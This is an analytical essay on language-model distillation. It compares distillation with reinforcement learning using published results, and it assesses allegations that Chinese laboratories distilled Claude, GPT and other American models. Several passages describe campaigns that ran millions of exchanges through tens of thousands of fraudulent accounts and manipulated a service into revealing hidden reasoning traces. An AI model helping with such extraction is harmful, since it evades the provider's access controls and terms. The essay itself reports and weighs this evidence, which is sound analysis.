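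| Model | AIME 2024 after distillation | GPQA-Diamond after distillation | AIME 2024 after further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% | – |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | – |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 43.1% |

(The first two columns of scores are DeepSeek's. R1 itself had already had extensive reinforcement learning.)

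In mathematics, the largest Qwen student scored about nine tenths as high as R1, and the smallest scored little more than a third as high. Even the smallest beat GPT-4o, which scored 9.3 per cent. Larger students did not always score higher. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0 per cent, slightly below the Qwen student with 32 billion.

Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, that much text would cost $80,000. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text that R1 had written, although Epoch says the students had access to R1's token probabilities. Because the fine-tuning described in the paper needed only text, an outsider who could get full traces from a closed model could have done the same.

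### Style without ability

Distillation looked much less promising three years before these results became routine. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

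The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model used a list 13 per cent of the time and the student 81 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 17 to 10 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for ChatGPT. The students also produced less toxic text, because they had learned from ChatGPT to decline certain requests.

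Even then, imitation worked on a narrow task. When the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions and trained on them, the same small model's score rose from 17 to 22 per cent, and the score of a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 20 to 27 per cent. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. They recommended improving open models by building better base models.

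R1's students did so much better partly because of their training data. R1's examples included long working and had nearly 30 times as many tokens in total as the ChatGPT conversations, which contained mostly finished answers. Better base models also helped, but perhaps less than one would expect. In Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 scored 20.5 on MATH, against 49.8 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Yet after training on R1's examples, a Llama student of the same size scored 50.4 per cent on AIME, not far below the 55.5 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student.

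The tests also changed, from Natural Questions, which measures recall of facts, to contest mathematics, where a student model can learn the method from examples. The 2023 warning still holds for facts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

Distillation can also make a good student worse. Kajitsuka and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, which had already had thorough post-training, on traces for contest problems. Most of them then scored lower in mathematics. The researchers next chose 15 tasks on which the teachers were, on average, more than 30 points ahead. In one comparison, students improved consistently on 11 of them. When two teachers differed a lot in performance, the stronger one was usually the better choice. On some tasks, though, the researchers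 found, as earlier studies had, that the strongest teacher can be too advanced for a small student.

Chinese developers can therefore expect to gain little from distillation in areas where their models are already good, such as school mathematics, and more in fields where American models are far ahead.

### A teacher that marks the student's own work

When a student model trains on finished answers, it always continues text that the teacher wrote, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem exposure bias. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves come in positions that a novice will rarely reach.

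In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher scores every token of it:

reward for a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a 50 per cent chance and the teacher would have given it 5 per cent, the reward is −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to choose that token in that position. If the student gave it 30 per cent and the teacher would have given it 90, the reward is +1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning might give one reward for an attempt of several thousand tokens. This method gives one for each token, so the student learns faster.

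*Muted Distillation* (2026) describes a side effect of the reward. The reward penalises the student for giving weight to tokens the teacher rates as unlikely, but not for leaving out some of the teacher's good alternatives. The student may therefore end up using only one way of solving a problem when the teacher can use several.

Alibaba used this method for its smaller Qwen3 models, after training them on text generated by larger ones. It reports that distillation gave better results for small models than the four-stage post-training used for its largest models, and took a tenth of the GPU hours. But the method requires the teacher's probability for each token, and normally requires both models to have the same vocabulary, so developers can't use it with most closed models.

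It also works less well over long attempts. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) finds that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable the further the student gets into its own answer. According to *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, a study from Apple, the guidance helps mainly on failed attempts and tends to be noise on successful ones.

A closed model can still grade the student's attempts. A developer can use its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, and can also ask it for written comments. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which a judge comments on the student's attempt and a second model, which can be a copy of the student, receives the comments as input. The comments help the second model make better predictions than the student, and the student trains to match those predictions. Because the judge supplies only text, the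 method works even if the judge's owner hides its probabilities or the judge uses a different vocabulary from the student.

Nathan Lambert doubts that Chinese laboratories use the strongest American models as graders in large reinforcement learning runs. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), he argues that such grading is messy, that it wouldn't raise performance much, and that the strongest models cost too much to use on so many attempts.

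### Starting reinforcement learning

Alibaba's training of its largest Qwen3 model shows where distilled text fits in:

1. Alibaba collected problems with checkable answers, and dropped those that an older model could solve without reasoning step by step.
2. QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba reasoning model, wrote several solutions to each problem. Alibaba removed those that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guesses, along with some that had other faults.
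3. It fine-tuned the new model briefly on a selection of the rest. This step is called a cold start. Alibaba kept it short on purpose, to leave room for improvement.
4. It then ran reinforcement learning on 3,995 other problems. In 170 training steps, the model's AIME score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 per cent.

Alibaba used its own model as the teacher here. A developer distilling a competitor's model would use that model as the teacher in the second step. The developer can also add text generated by the competitor's model earlier, during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses carefully selected data.

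Researchers disagree about whether distillation or reinforcement learning improves a model more. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters for over 10,000 steps, and the resulting model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead distilled R1 into the same base model, the score was 72.6 per cent. But in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained base models from several families on the same mathematics questions with one method or the other, and reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy in every case but one.

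The choice of teacher probably explains most of the difference. DeepSeek's teacher, R1, has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as its student. Most of the students in the later study learned from a weaker teacher, a model with 14 billion parameters that had become good at these questions through reinforcement learning. The two results suggest that distillation works better than reinforcement learning only when the teacher is far more capable than the student.

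In the later study, distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results, though the researchers had the resources to test the combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters. They explain the result with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did when k was large. The distilled students made more mistakes on a single attempt but could solve more problems at least occasionally.

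Reinforcement learning needs occasional success, because in GRPO a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8 per cent of groups of eight attempts will include a success. If distillation raises its success rate to one in ten, 57 per cent of groups will include one.

Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that this head start is most of what distillation provides. He thinks the large gains come from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, and that cutting Chinese developers off from American models wouldn't hold them back much. A developer without a teacher can have its model try each problem many times, then fine-tune it on the successes. He says the harder part is usually building varied practice tasks with rewards that the model can't cheat, and that getting the first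 successes is rarely the bottleneck. Zyphra itself distils other models because that is cheaper than paying human experts to write examples.

DeepSeek's experiments support part of this. It trained R1-Zero, a sister model to R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model, without example traces. R1-Zero scored 77.9 per cent on AIME, almost as high as R1. The base model might have seen other models' reasoning on the web by late 2024, so DeepSeek's test of an older model is also relevant. That small mathematics model dates from August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. It scored 22.3 per cent on AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 per cent for the version with ordinary post-training.

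However, R1-Zero was much worse than R1 at other things. It scored 12.2 per cent on a test of editing code in several programming languages, against 53.3 per cent for R1, and 46.6 per cent on following instructions, against 83.3 per cent. Examples matter more in areas where a computer can't easily check the result. Millidge also concedes that starting without a teacher takes more compute. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to produce each correct example, which is hardest for developers that are short of chips.

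Lambert reaches a conclusion similar to Millidge's. He thinks distillation matters mainly in fine-tuning and midtraining, and that it is probably most useful when a model is first being trained in a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A Chinese developer could collect suitable problems, buy solutions from a frontier model and use them for a first round of fine-tuning.

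Developers would still have a lot of work to do. Fine-tuning sets have contained around a million prompts, and finding good prompts is now often harder than getting good answers to them. Developers would then need more data, more filtering and extensive reinforcement learning. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Lambert says the leading open projects have struggled to update their recipes with stronger teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. This conflicts with what Kajitsuka and colleagues found for teachers that differ a lot, but they studied narrow tasks, and the open projects were training general reasoning models.

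Lambert expects distillation to keep losing importance. Before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on examples accounted for a larger share of the improvement over the base model. Open-weight models have also become good enough to serve as teachers.

### How much compute distillation saves

The direct cost of distillation is small. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, give a formula for it:

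compute = 2 × teacher's parameters × tokens + 6 × student's parameters × tokens

The first term is the compute for writing the examples, and the second is the compute for training on them. If R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, writes 4 billion tokens and a student with 32 billion parameters trains on them, the total is about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than 1/3,000 of the compute Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1.

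Distillation looks more efficient than it is when a calculation leaves out the compute used to pretrain the model it starts from. Wani and colleagues, who work at Lenovo, calculate that creating a distilled model with 8 billion parameters is over 2,000 times as efficient as training an ordinary one from scratch. But their distilled model started out as the ordinary one, and they didn't count the compute used to pretrain it. With that included, the distilled model took slightly more compute than the ordinary one.

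Distillation's savings are better measured against the compute a developer would need to reach the same broad ability without a teacher model. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces that compute several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. It offers three pieces of evidence, which it calls patchy.

The first is the group of Qwen models distilled from R1. Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pretraining compute to match their scores on GPQA-Diamond, and orders of magnitude more to match their scores on MATH. The saving depends so much on the benchmark that we can infer little about general ability from either figure.

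Epoch also cites Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Olmo 3 was trained, so Epoch treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper bound on distillation's contribution.

The third piece of evidence is OpenAI's mini models. Epoch thinks, from their speed, that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. Yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But having fewer parameters mainly makes a model cheaper to run, and the saving in training could be quite different. OpenAI could also use the probabilities from its own teacher model, which an outside developer can't get.

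The "several-fold" estimate is therefore an informed guess about training a single model. None of this evidence covers experiments, which take most of a developer's research compute. A teacher's examples could spare a developer many experiments on how to get a model started on a new skill, but the developer would also have to run experiments to find out which teacher and examples improve a particular student. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

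Distillation also saves less if the student is too small. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of skills. This matters less for the leading Chinese models, which are much larger than the Qwen models distilled from R1. But a large student needs a large pretraining run, and no amount of text from a teacher's commercial service can provide the computing power for that.

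### Whether a student can pass its teacher

There are at least three ways for a student model to surpass its teacher, although Gudibande and colleagues thought that the teacher's ability roughly limits how capable a model can become through imitation alone.

A developer can make training data that are better than the teacher's usual work by discarding the teacher's mistakes. R1 solves 79.8 per cent of AIME problems on a single attempt, but 90.0 per cent at least once in 64 attempts. A developer that knows the correct answers can keep only the successful attempts. Identifying these is easy in mathematics and much harder for, say, an essay or a legal opinion.

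A student model can also learn from several teachers. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech recognition networks of the same design and averaged their predictions. One such network classified 58.9 per cent of short slices of sound correctly. The averaged predictions reached 61.1 per cent, and a single student trained on them reached 60.8 per cent. DeepSeek did something similar when it combined its specialist models into V4. A developer could also combine examples from Claude, GPT and Gemini, if each is best at something different.

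The third is reinforcement learning after distillation. It raised the AIME score of R1's largest Qwen student from 72.6 to 79.7 per cent, level with R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

Some students have outperformed their teachers on narrow tasks. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes a student with 0.6 billion parameters and a teacher with 8 billion, tested on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The student passed the teacher's score of 64.5 per cent when trained with a new variant of on-policy distillation. With the standard method, its training collapsed midway and it never caught up.

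A puzzle tests something much narrower than general ability. The best broad example is still Lambert's, of Anthropic's Sonnet overtaking Opus, but Anthropic owned both models and could distil one into the other without restrictions. DeepSeek's researchers compared distillation with reinforcement learning and concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, both of which take a lot of compute.

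## What is known of Chinese distillation of American models, and how much it explains

DeepSeek and Alibaba used their own models as teachers in the distillation experiments they describe in their main technical reports. Their alleged use of closed American models is much harder to study because most of the evidence comes from the companies that own those models and from the US government, and outsiders can't see the records behind it.

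### What American companies have disclosed

In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. According to Interconnects, OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had manipulated its service into revealing reasoning traces, which customers don't normally see. In a February 2026 letter to the House of Representatives, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek kept trying to distil frontier models and that most activity of this kind came from China, Caixin Global (2026) reports. At about the same time, Google reported frequent attempts to copy Gemini but named nobody, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* notes.

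Anthropic has given the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June it wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. That campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

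| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

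*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, gives totals of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. It cautions that these figures are minimums for different periods and come from one company's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and found that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

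Anthropic's attribution of the distillation campaigns looks stronger than its counts of the exchanges involved. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so people there reach it through resellers with networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. The accounts in the Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which one programmer with a coding agent could easily exceed. Anthropic says it can identify distillation by its content, because near-identical prompts on one narrow skill arrive tens of thousands of times. It hasn't said how much of each campaign's total fits that description.

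Anthropic's counts could also be too low. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that when customers use Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, the requests go to that company, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of them. The counts also exclude anything that Chinese developers took from GPT, Gemini or Grok.

OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI says the campaign to extract hidden reasoning began on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, all using one technique, and later found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts. It had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI is not sure that all these users belonged to one group but believes a core group was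 associated with Moonshot, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*.

### What the US government alleges

The White House took up the companies' complaint in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of industrial-scale distillation in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then instructed American diplomats by cable to raise the matter with other governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, TechRadar reported.

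Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He meant Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that several researchers complained there was no evidence for the claim. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had used distillation to make K3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*, but OpenAI made its own accusation two months later.

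The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their boldest claim is that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

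The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. They say MiniMax took reasoning traces and coding skills for its M2 model, and also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software work. They also report that StepFun used Claude and GPT models for Step 4, and that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5's output by mid-2026. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the strategy. That inference is weak, because a company can distill on a large scale without depending on it. The agencies give no measurement of how much any model gained from distillation.

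### What Chinese documents show

Chinese researchers have described some distillation of American models themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, in the November 2026 investigation that The Straits Times carried. These are some of the cases it found:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.
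- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them.
- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems. They trained a smaller model on the plans.

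This is the best evidence that the practice is common, because the researchers published it and had no reason to invent it. But it covers small models and academic projects, and none of the three cases involves a flagship such as Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4. Reuters also found that the Chinese government encourages distillation to spread cheap AI through industry, but found no document in which the government tells companies to distil American models. So the agencies are probably right that Beijing knows about the practice, but the Reuters findings don't show that Beijing directs it.

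One person told Reuters that Chinese developers have recently asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of training data. This may suggest that some of them have collected such data, since a company that never had would have less reason to ask.

### The denials, and American use of Chinese models

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported Anthropic's February accusations. After the September advisory, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer requests for comment, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*.

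China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, answered for them on 27 July, saying that the accusations lacked any factual basis. It pointed out that Chinese models are released very close in time to the American models they supposedly copy, and that some are ahead in certain skills. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes in its introduction that the ministry was rejecting the charge while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report for the state-run Global Times that the ministry again defended the practice as widespread on 9 September, calling distillation a neutral technique that developers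 everywhere use.

The countercharge that American companies also borrow from Chinese models is partly true. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to write early post-training data for its Inkling model. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build an agent. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes the borrowing as mutual. But Moonshot gives away Kimi's weights, so these companies didn't need false accounts to use it. Neither is a leading frontier developer, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google relies on Chinese models as teachers. American use of Kimi weakens the claim that distillation is inherently theft, but it doesn't show how much Chinese developers gained from distilling American models.

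### Do the dates fit?

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of those models existed. DeepSeek later updated both, and the agencies' timeline fits the updates better than the original releases.

| American model | Released | Earliest DeepSeek version it could plausibly have helped |
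|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3 (December 2024) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3 (December 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | R1 update (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2 (from September 2025) |
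| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 final version (December 2025) |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't names of OpenAI products. The first is probably GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is probably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025.

The list makes sense if the agencies count everything up to V3.2 as V3. In that case their dates are wrong, since Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, and the list doesn't support the most important accusation. R1 surprised the world because it reasoned nearly as well as o1, and o1 isn't on the list. The only listed models that DeepSeek could have used for the original R1 are from the GPT-4 family, none of which was a reasoning model. DeepSeek may well have obtained some of o1's reasoning, as OpenAI alleged, but the advisory adds no evidence for that claim.

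The list for Moonshot also has oddities. It includes GPT-3, a 2020 model whose output would have been very poor training data by 2025, and GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose licence lets anyone train on its output. It counts one Google image generator twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. The agencies seem to have listed every American model for which they had some trace of use, whether or not it contributed anything important to a Chinese model.

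The claim about Kimi K3 and Fable 5 depends on what Moonshot could have learned from Fable in at most about five weeks, with perhaps only three days of easy access. Fable 5 came out around 9 June 2026, based on the release delay that SemiAnalysis calculated, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a restriction on Fable 5 to 12 June.

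Moonshot could have collected a lot of text in three days. The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. At a tenth of that rate, Moonshot would have had about 190,000 exchanges after three days. If each contained 10,000 tokens, the total would have been 1.9 billion tokens, about half as many as in the R1 examples that DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student models. At the full Alibaba rate, it would have been 19 billion.

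Fine-tuning K3 on 20 billion tokens would take about seven hours on a cluster of 2,000 H800 chips running at a quarter of their peak speed. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so the training requires about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

The training that followed would have taken longer. According to third-party notes on *Kimi K3*, Moonshot pretrained the model, fine-tuned it, trained nine specialist models with reinforcement learning, and then distilled the specialists into the final model. Moonshot could have used Fable's output for fine-tuning if it hurried through the remaining stages, or added it late for some skills. The output could hardly have affected the model's design or its pretraining, which comes first and takes months. The White House claim is therefore believable if it means that Fable improved K3 after pretraining. Most of what K3 can do must have come from elsewhere, possibly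 including older Claude models that Moonshot had used for longer.

The campaign OpenAI described is an even weaker explanation for K3. It peaked eight days after Moonshot announced the model, so most of the material it collected could only have helped a successor such as K3.1 Pro.

MOFCOM's argument from close release dates has a similar weakness. If two models come out weeks apart, one can't have been the other's teacher throughout training. But a developer can distill from the previous generation until the new model comes out, then switch. MiniMax took only a day to switch to a new Claude model.

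### Converting exchanges into tokens

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects made the first useful estimate of the volume. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Coding agents resend the earlier conversation with every new request, so a count of all tokens includes much of the same text repeatedly. The new text in an exchange may be closer to 1,000 tokens.

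| Company | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.15 billion |
| Moonshot | 34 to 85 billion | 3.4 billion |
| MiniMax | 130 to 325 billion | 13 billion |
| Alibaba | 288 to 720 billion | 29 billion |

For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks a set ten times as large would have been quite reasonable. On his assumption, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba each collected more than a full fine-tuning set. On the lower assumption, Alibaba still did and MiniMax came fairly close.

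Pretraining sets are far larger. Even the highest figure for Alibaba is 2 per cent of the 33 trillion tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek V4. These campaigns could have changed post-training a lot but could not have replaced pretraining.

DeepSeek's detected use is tiny by either measure. Lambert thinks it will have had a negligible effect on V4 and was probably the work of a small team unknown to most of the company. CNAS considers the same numbers more significant. It calculates that even a third of the February total would be orders of magnitude larger than R1's fine-tuning set, which it puts at 6.4 billion tokens. But a third of Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens is 8 to 21 times that set, or about one order of magnitude larger. DeepSeek also collected only about 1 per cent of the total, which is less than R1's fine-tuning set.

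The number of tokens is also a rough measure of their value. Lambert says that a developer often uses many tokens to have a strong model clean or rewrite existing data, and ends up with a small amount of good training text. According to Anthropic, some campaigns collected tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning.

That last use complicates Beren Millidge's argument against the importance of distillation, because he considers good practice tasks harder to get than first successes. If Claude can write the tasks as well as solve them, it can help with what he sees as the harder part. Someone still has to build the environments and check that a model can't cheat, and running the attempts still requires chips.

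The campaigns seem to have cost little, so the fact that companies keep running them shows only that distillation helps somewhat. This weakens one of CNAS's main arguments, that capable companies in a fierce market would be making a remarkable strategic error if distillation weren't paying off. At an illustrative $20 per million tokens, MiniMax's exchanges would have cost $2.6 million to $6.5 million on Lambert's assumption, equivalent to 1 to 4 per cent of the $180 million the company spent on compute in the first nine months of 2025. Bulk subscriptions, which the agencies say the companies bought, would have made the text cheaper still. Until 2026, the companies also had little reason to expect sanctions.

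### How many months distillation could be worth

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs severalfold. By the lag formula, a threefold saving would shorten the developer's lag by 4.4 to 5.7 months, depending on g, the yearly growth in the frontier's effective compute.

Comparing the measured lag with the lag that a developer's compute alone would predict turns this into a share of the catch-up. If g is 12, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be 11.1 months behind. If it is actually four months behind, it has made up 7.1 months, and a threefold saving accounts for 5.3 of them, or 75 per cent. This share varies widely with the inputs. In this table, four months is Epoch's average lag on public benchmarks, and nine is the middle of Håvard Tveit Ihle's range for private ones.

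| Leader's compute advantage | Measured lag | Months made up | Share if distillation halves the compute needed | Share if it cuts it to a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 months | 7.1 | 47% | 75% |
| 10 times | 9 months | 2.1 | more than all | more than all |
| 20 times | 4 months | 10.5 | 32% | 51% |
| 20 times | 9 months | 5.5 | 61% | 97% |

Where the share attributed to distillation exceeds 100%, either distillation saves less than assumed or something else holds Chinese developers back, such as the compute they use to serve customers. The longer the real lag, the less catching up there is to explain. So someone who believes the private benchmarks can say both that Chinese models are further behind than they look and that distillation explains nearly all the catching up they have done despite their shortage of chips. But that catching up then amounts to only two to five months.

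The formula treats distillation as a multiplier on a developer's whole compute budget, while Epoch's guess covers only the training of a single model. The benefit also varies widely by skill, as Lambert points out. The table is more useful for ruling out extreme claims. If distillation cut compute needs tenfold, for instance, it would be worth 11 months, and a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute would have caught up by distillation alone.

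### Evidence from the pattern of progress

By Anthropic's counts, the companies that distilled most are not the closest to the frontier, which is some evidence against distillation having driven the catch-up. MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot and almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek, yet Moonshot makes the strongest open-weight model of the three. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic may have detected a larger share of some companies' distillation than of others', and the counts cover different periods. It still suggests that a developer's skill and base model matter more than how much text it collects.

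The timing also fits poorly with the theory that distillation narrowed the gap. By SCSP's approximate readings from a chart of Epoch's capability index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The campaigns that the agencies describe began in late 2024 at the earliest, and most of their examples are from 2025 and 2026. So most of the narrowing came before the best-documented distillation, and the gap grew during its first year. SCSP, which favours strong action against distillation, says that convergence doesn't establish causation.

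This isn't decisive, since GPT-4's text was easy to obtain in 2023 and 2024 and nobody tracked how much was collected. Chinese developers were also new to language models then, which made it easier to close a large gap with ordinary engineering. The gap narrowed again in 2026, as the known campaigns grew, and SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. That could be evidence that distillation helped, but K3 was also a much larger model than K2, with a new design.

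Chinese releases tend to follow American ones in the same skill by a few months, as happened first with reasoning models and then with coding agents. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would other advantages of following. A developer that sees a new kind of model knows that the idea works, can read the published research on it, and trains for the benchmarks that customers have started to look at. American companies also follow one another within months.

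The Decoder proposed a cleverer test. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at hacking, scoring less than half as much as the leading American models on one test. Claude's public versions block advanced requests about attacking computers. A model trained on Claude's answers would therefore see many good examples of programming but hardly any of hacking, and would end up with K3's mix of strengths and weaknesses. On this view, K3's weakness at hacking is a sign that it learned its stronger skills from Claude.

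But K3's weakness has other possible causes. Hacking ability at the frontier had jumped only in April, so any follower would have been behind in July. To write working attacks, a model also needs long practice through reinforcement learning in environments where it can try things out, which takes a lot of compute. K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 on a software security test after heavier post-training, which wouldn't have been possible if the teacher model's refusals were what limited K3.

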